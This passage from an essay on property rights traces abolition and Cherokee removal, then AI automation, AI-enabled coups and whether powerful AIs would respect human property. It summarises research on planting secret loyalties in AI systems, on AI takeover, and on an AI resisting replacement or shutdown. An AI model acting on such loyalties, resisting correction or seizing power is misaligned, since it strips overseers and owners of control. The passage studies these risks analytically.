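The historian Eric Williams gave these values less credit. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the West Indian sugar economy was declining and that Britain's industrial capitalists no longer needed it. In his account, abolition therefore cost Britain little, and moral outrage helped to disguise the economic motives behind it. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was thriving when Parliament attacked it. Trade with the British West Indies reached its highest share of Britain's overseas trade, 21 percent, between 1803 and 1807.

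Drescher has the better argument about 1807, and Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's decline thesis discredited. Williams's argument is stronger for 1833, when Parliament voted to free the slaves already in the colonies. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. But the 1807 ban had cut off the planters' supply of new slaves, so a moral victory may have caused part of the decline that later made slavery easier to abolish.

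The slaves also made slavery less profitable by rebelling. Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, found that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where revolts had taken place. He argues that revolts reduced the value of slaves, which made owners more willing to give them up for compensation. This strategic reason for abolition probably worked alongside the moral ones.

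### Twenty million pounds for the slaveholders

The 1833 Act began to free more than 800,000 people and gave their owners £20 million for the loss of their "property" (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*). That was about £25 for each slave. The total was about 5 percent of Britain's GDP and 40 percent of the Treasury's annual income (The Conversation, 2023, *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position*). The freed people received no compensation, and the Act let their former owners make them work without pay for up to six more years. After another petition campaign, Parliament ended this forced labour in 1838.

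Most abolitionists opposed compensating slaveholders because they thought nobody could rightfully own a person. Kaufmann and Pape explain that Parliament approved compensation largely because its upper-class members did not want to set any precedent that might harm private property. By 1833 the slaveholders had only 12 to 19 reliable supporters in the Commons, so they could hardly have forced the payment through by themselves. Belief in property seems to have protected unpopular owners after they had lost most of their power.

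Marginal Revolution describes the planters' compensation partly as a bribe, and argues that no other way to end slavery was both practical and peaceful. The planters did have some bargaining power, since the government first offered them a £15 million loan, then changed it to a larger grant after they objected. But sympathy from other property owners must have made it easier for them to bargain. In 1833 Parliament acted on a norm against slavery at considerable expense, much of it from respecting the property claims of the slaveholders it had condemned.

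### Buying land from people who could not refuse

Between the early seventeenth century and the end of the nineteenth, Native Americans lost nearly all the land that is now the United States. The law professor Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that they lost it through a mix of consent and coercion. Early English settlers were too weak to seize much land and competed with the French for Indian allies, so they usually bought land instead. Indians sold it for alliances and manufactured goods, and after epidemics had killed much of their population, they had more land than they could use. In the 1760s one colonial dealer complained that Indians bargained so well he could hardly buy land without overpaying.

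Independence made the Indians' position much worse. The British government had tried to keep settlers off land that nobody had bought from the Indians, but the new American governments depended on voters who wanted it. Most Indians had sided with Britain, and in the 1780s the United States claimed they had forfeited their land. By the 1790s it was buying land again, because constant war with the tribes cost more than paying them.

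In *Johnson v M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court decided whether Indians could sell their land to private buyers. One side's title came from speculators who had bought directly from the Illinois and Piankeshaw tribes before the Revolution, and the other's came from the federal government. No Indians took part in the case. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the government's buyer, holding that Indians had a right to occupy their land, but that European discovery had given the discovering nation, and later the United States, the sole right to buy it from them. He stated the basis of this rule openly: "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny." Without competing buyers, the tribes had to accept the government's price or keep land that settlers were already entering.

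Settlers treated Indians much like full owners while the settlers were weak, and reduced the Indians' rights as the balance of power changed. This fits well with the epiphenomenal argument that legitimacy follows power.

### The Cherokees win in court

The Cherokees had treaties with the United States that guaranteed their land in the Southeast. They also had farms, a written constitution and a newspaper. Georgia wanted the land, especially after prospectors found gold there, and declared that its own laws applied to it. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed President Andrew Jackson to offer eastern tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own.

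Georgia then imprisoned a missionary, Samuel Worcester, for living among the Cherokees without a state licence. In *Worcester v Georgia* (1832), Marshall's court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave Cherokee land to white citizens through a lottery, and Jackson did nothing to protect the Cherokees. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up the land for $5 million and territory in the West. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers began forcing out the roughly 16,000 Cherokees who had stayed, and by a common estimate about 4,000 of them died.

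In a review of Banner's book for the London Review of Books, the historian Eric Foner doubts that purchases like these deserve the name. American armies often defeated a tribe and then had it sign a treaty selling its land, which Foner calls conquest. A victory in 1794, for example, led to a treaty that transferred most of Ohio.

He seems right about the outcome. *Whose America?* (Younger, 2005) puts Indian land at about 4 percent of the country. For most tribes, the norm of buying land brought some payment and perhaps some delay.

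But the norm nearly did more for the Cherokees. The House passed the Removal Act by 102 votes to 97, so three switched votes would have defeated it. Much of the opposition came from New England, where settlers had taken most of the Indian land long before. Opponents there could defend the Cherokees' rights without giving up land that their own voters wanted.

Treaties also had effects that the people who imposed them did not intend. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma, which the United States had promised in treaties of the 1830s, still existed for purposes of criminal law because Congress had never abolished it. The Creeks could not have enforced those promises themselves. The ruling decided who could prosecute crimes there and did not return any land, so present landowners lost little.

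### Creatures too weak to resist

Hume included his helpless rational creatures in a series of examples meant to show that justice has merit only because it is useful. If there were more than enough of everything, nobody would bother to divide it into yours and mine. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever could save them, whoever owns it. Likewise, rules of property would never develop between us and the creatures, because we would gain nothing by restraining ourselves, and so "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

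We would still owe these creatures gentle treatment, so a man who starved one would be doing wrong, but he would not be violating its property if he took its spare coat.

Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, objects that people can have rights under rules they had no part in making. Children don't make the law, but it protects them. She therefore thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the creatures could not depend on the strong to make rules that protect them. On this reading, Hume is predicting how the strong will behave, and they might still choose to protect the weak.

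Baier also thinks Hume was really writing about women. His earlier *Treatise* had not made equal power a condition of justice, but it had described how society imposes stricter duties of chastity on women than on men. That raises the question of whether women had agreed to these rules or men had imposed them.

Other philosophers have read Hume's passage as a moral claim and debated it. Thomas Reid replied in 1788 that a theory must be false if it denies rights to rational creatures because they cannot defend themselves. Brian Barry made the related objection in 1989 that a theory of justice based on mutual advantage leaves out the people who most need justice. David Gauthier, who defended such a theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted that it excludes those who cannot contribute to cooperation. Hume's appeal to usefulness also depends on whose interests count. If the creatures' interests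 counted, a rule protecting their possessions would be useful.

Real groups have rarely been as helpless as Hume's creatures. He wrote that Europeans were "tempted" to imagine Indians in this position, which suggests he thought the Europeans were wrong. Enslaved people in the British colonies rebelled and also used the law. *Improper and Almost Rebellious Conduct*, an article on their legal politics, describes a long dispute over whether they were private property or royal subjects entitled to legal protection. Humans living among much more powerful machines might fit Hume's description better than either group did.

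### When legitimacy has restrained the strong

Captives on Brazilian slave ships in the 1840s could do nothing to help or hurt Britain, which makes them close to Hume's case. Britain protected some of them at considerable cost, so legitimacy sometimes seems to have force of its own.

It had this force because the believers had votes that governments needed. Kaufmann and Pape add that rulers are more likely to take up a moral cause that requires sacrifice when their hold on power is insecure, when the cause makes them look more legitimate without upsetting the political order at home, and when its supporters could ally with more than one party. British governments could attack the slave trade without hurting most of their voters, except by making sugar somewhat more expensive, whereas Georgia's politicians could not protect the Cherokees without denying land to the people who elected them.

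Belief in property also protects owners better when their claims resemble those of the people in power. An MP with an estate in Kent could worry that freeing slaves without compensating their owners would set a precedent for taking his land. A congressman with a farm had less reason to worry that taking Cherokee land would endanger his own, because *Johnson v M'Intosh* had put Indian land in a separate legal category. Norway's shares would be safer if other investors thought a seizure threatened them too, and less safe if a government could persuade them that state funds were a special case.

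The evidence that legitimacy can protect the powerless is limited. Kaufmann and Pape consider Britain's campaign against the slave trade the only clear case of a state accepting such heavy losses for a moral aim abroad. The campaign also gave people freedom rather than property, and Hume might have classed that freedom as gentle treatment. In Britain's own colonies, Parliament paid £20 million to the slaveholders and gave the freed people no land.

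## Property norms when the powerful no longer need human help

Georgia needed surveyors, lottery clerks and soldiers to take the Cherokees' land, and it found enough of them. A ruler whose staff thought such an order wrong would have had more trouble. Hume wrote that governors have only opinion to support them, and gave the sultans of Egypt as an example. A sultan could drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamluks, the slave soldiers who guarded him, by their opinion. Weber thought a ruler could sometimes stop claiming legitimacy in front of his subjects, as long as he and his staff shared an interest in keeping those subjects down. But he doubted that pay and habit were reliable enough reasons for the staff to obey.

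A norm can restrain a ruler who does not believe in it if the people who carry out his orders do. In the inequality R + O + I > G, their refusal to obey is part of O, the outside cost of taking property. If machines could do their work, this part of O might disappear.

### What refusal can do

In April 1952 President Truman took over most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court, which has no soldiers to enforce its decisions, ruled that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back the same day. If he had ignored the ruling, he would have needed officials and steel managers to keep following orders the Court had declared unlawful.

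Suppose a seizure needs the cooperation of 20 officials, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

0.95²⁰ = 36 percent.

If perfectly obedient machines replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. (The numbers are invented.)

A ruler can also dismiss people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned rather than obey, his deputy also refused, and the third in line fired the prosecutor. But the resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon soon had to accept a new prosecutor. Refusal can matter even when it fails to stop an order, because other people can take it as a sign that something is wrong.

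Some seizures already need very few people. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, mostly by telling financial institutions not to carry out the bank's instructions. The institutions' staff probably thought the order was justified, but the case also shows that freezing entries in a register takes little labour. Norway's shares are also entries in a register, so automation would remove less protection from them than from a farm with a family living on it.

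### Replacing the staff

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states have served their people fairly well largely because they needed those people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Security forces can restrain a government by refusing particular orders, or by overthrowing it or letting others do so if it treats them or their families too badly. AI could weaken both restraints by taking over surveillance and fighting. It could also replace the officials and judges who now use discretion in applying the law.

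This can happen without anyone planning it, because a government that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind rivals that automate. Machines appeal to rulers because, if a ruler can control them, they don't take bribes or build a following of their own. Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in relying on the state to share out the wealth from AI, because citizens who live on such payments no longer fund the government, and the government gains economic power over them. The redistribution that Trammell proposes has this problem, since it makes everyone's holdings depend on the state's continued goodwill.

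Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a deliberate version in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, and the systems might pass it on to later ones they help design. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup. In each case a small group could do what used to take thousands of willing people.

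*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that if power comes to depend on land, resources and control of AI, powerful people will no longer have an incentive to invest in everyone else. In an earlier essay of the same name, Drago compared advanced AI to coal or oil, because it takes great wealth to develop and a few companies will control it. But he told the podcast Limitless that losing the incentive to care about people does not guarantee that governments and companies will stop caring.

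### What oil states suggest

The closest existing examples are rentier states, which are funded mainly by revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their people. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a government becomes less answerable to its citizens when it depends on them less.

Wealthy owners can lose their property when the state does not depend on them for income, as happened in Saudi Arabia. In November 2017 the government detained hundreds of princes, ministers and businessmen, who were among the richest people in the country, and accused them of corruption. It held many of them in a luxury hotel in Riyadh and later said it had recovered more than $100 billion in settlements.

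Norway treats its citizens well despite its oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any, and its government still needs taxpayers. Researchers also disagree about whether oil hinders democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that it tends to, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found in 2011 that it generally does not. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one about AI: oil money can make a government less dependent on its people, but even the richest oil state still needs human guards.

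A ruler with an automated army would still need people to train the models, run the data centres and fix what breaks. He would depend on fewer people, but each would have a great deal of power, so he would not obviously be safer. In 1250, slave soldiers called mamluks killed the sultan they served and took over Egypt. But a small staff is easier to pay off, and its members may have little in common with the owners whose property the ruler wants.

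The argument also depends on machines eventually becoming good enough at all of this work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while armies still needed soldiers, much of the old restraint would remain.

### When the owners are not needed either

Automation could also reduce R, the cost that comes from the owner. Olson's settled bandit leaves farmers part of the harvest so that they will plant again. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that AI removes this reason to spare owners, even billionaires. In its example, a government at war arrests the shareholders of companies that consist almost entirely of machines and takes their shares. Ownership changes in a database, and the next day the same machines go on building the same missiles. Countries that respect property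 do better today because people work and invest less when they expect the state to rob them, but an obedient machine would produce just as much for a new owner.

In a note to their essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel unintentionally support this. They write that a state that owned all the capital would not have to plan everything centrally, because AI managers could compete with each other and try out new products on its behalf. If so, one of the best practical arguments for private ownership would be much weaker.

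Mobile capital might give some owners more protection. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries who puts all new investment in the second when the first raises its tax on capital. If capital earns 5 percent a year, he will have twice as much in the second country as in the first after around a decade, but if it earns 100 percent, this takes no more than a year. A government that robbed investors could therefore fall behind quickly in a fast-growing automated economy. This would help Norway protect money it has yet to invest, but not recover shares that the United States had already frozen.

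*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* also concedes that people might keep some useful role alongside machines. The argument is strongest if they keep none.

### The dispute over capital

Many people expect owners to do very well out of AI. Astral Codex Ten summarises an influential version of this view, in which nobody can get rich by working or founding a company once machines do all the work. Everyone also gets about equally good investment advice, so existing fortunes all grow at the same rate, and whoever was rich at the start stays rich.

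Trammell and Patel reach a similar conclusion, but they assume rather than argue that property survives. They examine what would happen to inequality if capital could replace labour. They say the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is presumably to spread power widely, and that otherwise the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds.

They argue that people could keep democratic control of the state. In their view, power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and AI may spread the ability to do damage. Societies would have to deliberately keep that power widely shared, much as people go to the gym now that work no longer keeps them fit. Kulveit objected, in a comment on Trammell's essay, that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. He added that if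 the threat did work, a government would have a strong reason to control or shrink the population that posed it. His objection seems right, so a right to vote that rests on the power to start an epidemic would do little to secure people's property.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people will respect private property indefinitely and on an unlimited scale, even when somebody owns whole galaxies. He grants that their conclusion follows from these assumptions but sees no reason to accept them, particularly in an essay that proposes heavy taxes on wealth. He calls such taxes the nice way of not respecting property, which goes too far, since people can tax an owner heavily and still recognise his title. He is more convincing when he argues that once people without capital have no leverage, whatever they receive is charity,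 whether it comes from the state or from the rich.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) makes a different objection, which would hold even if nobody stole anything. It compares humanity to the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and still lost its dominant position. New wealth came from factories and railways, whose founders often needed little money from landowners. Investors today cannot buy a share of everything, because much growth happens in new firms closed to outside investors. Owners also have limited control over managers, who know much more about the business, and this gap in knowledge would widen if the managers were machines.

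The essay's central argument is that small losses compound. Suppose today's owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment. After n rounds they hold 0.99ⁿ of their original share, which falls below half after 69 rounds. If they lose 10 percent each time, it takes only seven. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. The owners may still get much richer in absolute terms, as the essay expects, while losing nearly all their influence.

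In this calculation, humanity as a whole loses out only if the newcomers are machines. If the law did not let machines own anything, the lost share would go to other people, such as founders. The comparison with aristocrats is also looser than it looks, since British landowners began to decline only about a century after the first factories. But their decline does show that owners can keep secure title to property that matters less and less.

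### Why the old rules might last anyway

The people who end up in control of AI will have grown up with property law, and most will own a great deal themselves. Respect for property can outlast the conditions that produced it. AI owners might protect small shareholders for the same reasons that MPs compensated slaveholders in 1833. Norms usually weaken as one generation replaces another, but if medicine let the rich live for centuries, as Astral Codex Ten considers possible, the generation that learned to respect property could stay in charge.

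Comfortable habits protect less well against a large temptation. The MPs also needed other members of their class to respect property, while a man with his own machine army might soon notice that he had no such need.

A fast transition could also leave the rules in place. If machines took over most work within three or four years, legislatures might not have time to rewrite property law, and the machines would start out administering the existing registers and contracts. Trammell and Patel add that AI agents may be much easier than people to commit to a fixed policy, so an owner might be able to bind those who manage his fortune long after his death. But even a fast transition would leave time for seizures, since Truman took the steel mills with a single order. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that the transition will take many decades or even centuries,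 which would leave plenty of time to change the rules.

Rivalry among the powerful is probably a better reason to expect some rules to survive. Astral Codex Ten suggests that several AI companies and governments might hold each other in check, so that no coalition is strong enough to overthrow the existing order. Each would want to know which data centres and mines the others would defend, since fighting over them would be ruinous. The possessor rule works well in that situation.

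It is less clear whether such rules would cover anyone else. A convention of respecting only the property of those who can fight is hard to apply among near equals, but the difference in power between a company with a million robots and a pensioner with ten shares is obvious. The pensioner would be safest if his shares were recorded in the same register as everyone else's, under the same rules, so that the powerful could not take them without casting doubt on their claims to their own shares.

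### Machines that refuse

If human refusal protected owners, developers could try to build refusal into the machines. Cullen O'Keefe and his colleagues proposed this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that they want AI agents to reject illegal actions even when these would serve the person giving the orders. The law already expects this of human agents. An employee who burns down a competitor's warehouse on his boss's orders commits a crime, and this stops the boss from using him as a mere tool. O'Keefe and his colleagues call a machine without any such duty an "AI henchman".

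Human law does not always fit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to software. Some actions are also harmless when one person does them but damaging when huge numbers of fast AI agents do. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) suggests that AI agents may come to write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it. The rules meant to restrain them could then be partly their own work.

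For owners, the biggest gap in protection is that a law-following machine would refuse to help only with unlawful seizures. If Congress passed an act confiscating Norway's shares and the courts upheld it, the machine would help carry it out more reliably than human officials would.

Developers' published rules go somewhat further. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed many people's cooperation and that replacing those people with AI could remove an important check. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if Anthropic makes the request. It also forbids Claude from ever helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should support checks and balances even when the law does not require it, the constitution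 says, because laws may fail to prevent dangerous concentrations of power or may change to allow them. But the document applies only to Anthropic's general models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid models from doing anything illegal or gathering money, computing power or other resources as a goal of their own. OpenAI also promises in them not to let anyone use its models to erode participation in civic processes.

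Both documents include instructions to respect intellectual property but little about other people's holdings in general. A model asked to help move Norway's shares would have to rely on broader rules about obeying the law and not harming third parties, which models may or may not follow reliably. Both companies also discourage their models from reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative, with good reason, since a model can easily misjudge what it sees. But this means that a refusal may stay in a private log, unlike the public resignation of Nixon's attorney general.

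Astral Codex Ten suggests that the White House ask AI companies to make their models side with the government over the company in a conflict, to stop company owners from taking over. This might protect most people under a democratic government, but it would give a president who wanted to seize property the obedient staff that earlier rulers lacked.

Copies of a single model are also likely to refuse together or obey together, unlike the 20 officials in the example above. If the model refuses such an order 5 percent of the time and every copy decides alike, the seizure goes ahead in 95 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for the human officials. If its developers train it to refuse 99 percent of the time, the seizure goes ahead in 1 percent of cases. Trained refusal could be a much better safeguard than human conscience or a much worse one, depending on how the model is trained. A ruler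 would have to win over only the few people who control that training.

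## Whether AI systems would respect human property

Training AI systems to refuse bad orders protects owners only while somebody controls the training. If the systems became powerful enough to ignore their makers, people would keep their houses and shares only if the systems did not take them. Hume thought that creatures too weak to resist could hold no property against the strong, and humans might then be in that position.

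Guive Assadi is more hopeful in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last revised on 3 January 2026. He works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes letting AIs earn wages, sign contracts and own things, so that they would lose something if property stopped being safe. The proposal is for future systems with lasting goals, and he thinks such rights would make little sense for the models available when he wrote.

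### Why machines might leave people's property alone

Assadi's argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Many AIs will exist, with different levels of ability.
2. They will not be able to coordinate perfectly.
3. Each will need its own property to be secure.
4. Taking property from humans would make every AI's property less secure.
5. A new rule that protected only AIs would cost them more than they gained from it.
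6. So AIs will leave human property alone, even when humans do no useful work.

AIs could respect human property without caring about people. In the inequality R + O + I > G, both R and I could be zero. The possessor rule fails against a taker who is sure to win, so respect for human property would depend entirely on O, which here means the reactions of other AIs.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily defeat them in a war. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make everyone wonder whose property would be taken next, and people would then work and invest less.

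In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi adds the example of Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Civil war explains part of that collapse. Russian peasants also grew less grain once the state started taking it, but people who live off their shares produce nothing, so robbing them would not directly reduce output.

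### How much would the AIs have to fear?

A simple calculation shows how large the fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth and equally strong AIs own the rest. Count what each AI would have if the AIs owned everything as 1, so that each starts with 1 − h. If they seize human property and divide it, each has 1. But there is now a probability q that somebody will later take all of it, so each expects 1 − q. The seizure pays only if

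1 − q > 1 − h,

which means only if h is greater than q.

If humans own half of everything, a seizure has to create at least a 50 percent risk to deter the AIs, but if humans own 2 percent, a 2 percent risk is enough. Alaska is like the second case, since a trillion dollars is less than 1 percent of American household wealth. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever people do, because they will earn more and invest it. On this calculation, humans would be safest after that had happened, and in most danger if AIs became able to rob them while humans still owned nearly everything.

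Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, doubted that the AIs would see much risk. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but AIs that do all the work could distinguish between those who produce something and those who don't, and expect to remain producers.

Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. If weak, medium and strong AIs all work, the weak ones can foresee a day when nobody will want to hire them and they will live on their savings, as humans already do. A rule that lets others rob the useless would then apply to them. Patel makes a similar comparison with pensioners. Americans with six-figure salaries give roughly a fifth of their income to old people because refusing would be more trouble than paying. But pensioners can vote, and most taxpayers expect to be old one day.

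The strongest AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but Assadi thinks they could still fear a kind of general strike, in which weaker AIs demanded more pay once they no longer trusted their employers. Filan objected that the strong could destroy the weak and run copies of themselves on the same computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi answered that computers are easy to break, so the weak could wreck theirs first. He also expects small, cheap models to remain the best choice for repetitive jobs, in which case the strong would have to replace the small models they destroyed.

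The strongest part of Assadi's case is that it gives even selfish AIs a reason to protect owners who are no use to them, since those AIs may one day be obsolete owners themselves. This reason holds only if AIs plan far ahead, care what happens to them once they stop working, and see humans and obsolete AIs as the same kind of owner.

### Hens, mice and ice-cream sellers

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* disputes that last requirement. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. It argues that AIs could respect each other's property and take ours without contradiction, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. Two AIs dividing up the world would have no reason to agree that most of it belonged to humans, who could offer little resistance.

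History supports them more than Assadi allows. The gold miners who drove out Mexicans and Chinese went on respecting each other's claims, and the taking of Indian land did not make white farmers' titles less secure. The strong have often robbed one group without making everyone else feel unsafe, as long as the groups were easy to tell apart, and humans and machines would be very easy to tell apart.

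Assadi argued that people don't trade with animals mainly because animals cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can understand an offer from an AI. He cited the AI researcher Katja Grace's example of ants, which could do useful work such as cleaning pipes if anyone could explain the job to them. Filan replied that a pig seems to understand not wanting to die, and people kill it anyway. Assadi said that animals don't spare others in return, and that most people have never imagined that a stronger species might judge them by their treatment of pigs, but AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan noted that most people who work on the dangers of AI know this too, and still eat meat.

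Assadi also compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man can't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but the company doesn't take his cart. The comparison is weak because a government much stronger than Amazon protects them both. A group of powerful AIs might have no such government above it.

His historical cases have a similar problem. He points out that conquerors seldom took everything. The Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the inhabitants instead, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. But the Mongols could tax Chinese farmers only because the farmers grew something. Olson's stationary bandit shows restraint for the same reason, and it would not protect people whose work was worth nothing.

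Assadi thinks removing the Cherokees was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. He prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of encouraging Indians to take up modern farming so that they would need less land. But in the interview he describes the land transfers under that policy as partly coerced sales, which would have left the Indians with perhaps a tenth of their land. So even the restraint he thinks rational could leave the weaker side without most of its property. He is most worried by the case of Tasmania, where British settlers met a people with very simple technology and no government to bargain with, and almost none of the Tasmanians survived.

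Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. It is easy to predict that the human residents would take over, though nobody could say when. The comparison is a stronger argument against the hope that humans will go on owning and running nearly everything than against Assadi's expectation that they will keep a small and shrinking share. This is because people might well let the mice keep one park if taking it away would cause trouble among the people themselves.

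### One machine, or several that can read each other's minds

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it plausible, but not certain, that a single AI would make a breakthrough and overtake all its rivals, leaving it with nobody to fear. They add that several AIs might merge, or jointly build a successor that pursued a mixture of their goals, with much the same result. Assadi agrees that his argument fails if one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. This is a large part of why he still puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction at around 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, though he thinks it might be twice as high if they don't.

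AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds. People have to judge each other's honesty by behaviour, so a theft from one person gives others reason to distrust the thief. An AI that could examine another AI directly might see that it steals only from humans, and keep trading with it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans could not join arrangements that depend on such inspection, because they could not tell an honest design from one built to cheat them.

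Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. He argues that neural networks can't easily understand even their own workings, and that if two AIs jointly built a third to enforce their agreement, one could hide a flaw in it. He may be right that distrust will never disappear. But the gold miners knew whose claims were safe without any special insight into each other's minds, so AIs may not need much either.

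Imperfect coordination could also hurt humans. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, and that others might follow once one had started. With 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tries is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

Assadi hopes the AIs would police each other, as he thinks the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. The government chose not to, largely because the settlers' side had the votes.

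### How long machines and people will need each other

Assadi's argument depends on AI progress being gradual. If AIs spend decades working alongside people, they will save and invest under human law, and by the time they no longer need humans they will have a lot to lose from changing it.

Progress might instead speed up suddenly if AIs began improving their own software. Assadi follows a model in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because better software then supplies enough extra research to make the next improvement come sooner, and slows if r is below 1. He puts the probability that r has been above 1 in recent years at about half. But developers were also adding chips and data in those years, and they would have no time to get more during a sudden acceleration, so he gives such an acceleration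 a 5 to 10 percent chance. He also notes that AI skills were uneven when he wrote. Models could solve mathematics olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight, and could not fully replace even junior programmers.

Parts of that description soon became outdated. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of Assadi's examples, could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models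 to produce the ratings behind these figures.

These figures suggest that the period in which AIs and people need each other could be shorter than Assadi expects, though they do not show that r is above 1, since developers also kept adding chips. The law still treats AIs as things that companies own, so AIs have not begun to acquire the property that is supposed to tie them to the system.

### Peace through trade

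Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to hold property and make contracts, but for a different reason. They think that under current law humans and advanced AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a further reason to shut it down.

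Salib and Goldstein argue that a legal right not to be switched off would not prevent war between humans and AIs, because humans could not credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more capable. They prefer many small deals. For example, people might supply an AI with computing power in exchange for a medicine. Both sides would gain a little from each deal and would lose all future deals if they went to war.

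Suppose trade with humans is worth v a year to an AI, and each year there is a 5 percent chance that the trade ends for some unrelated reason. The AI can then expect v / 0.05, or 20v, in total. It prefers trade to an attack worth G only if 20v is greater than G. If human work becomes less useful, v falls but G does not, since land and power stations are still worth just as much to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think, because of comparative advantage. In an invented example, an AI could check a row of servers in an hour, but would lose $1,000 by not spending that hour designing medicines. It would still gain by hiring a person who takes ten hours and charges $300. But if the AI could rent a simple robot to do the job for $5, the person would have to work for less than 50 cents an hour to compete. Comparative advantage can keep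 people employed at a wage too low to live on, and the AI would then have little reason to keep the peace.

Assadi's proposal doesn't depend on people working, which makes it more relevant to a fully automated economy. He also thinks that paying AIs wages would push companies to build trustworthy ones, since a company would recover its training costs only if the AI wanted to repay it. Filan pointed out that a company able to build such an AI could make it do whatever people wanted, and would hardly need the property rights. Assadi answered that the rights are meant for later AIs, which may drift away from the goals of the first ones.

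If an AI owns property, courts also have something to take from it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, compare this with maritime law, which allows a court to seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. A court could seize an AI's operating funds in the same way. This would work best against less capable AIs, because a court cannot punish an AI that is strong enough to defy it.

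### Rules that machines learn from people

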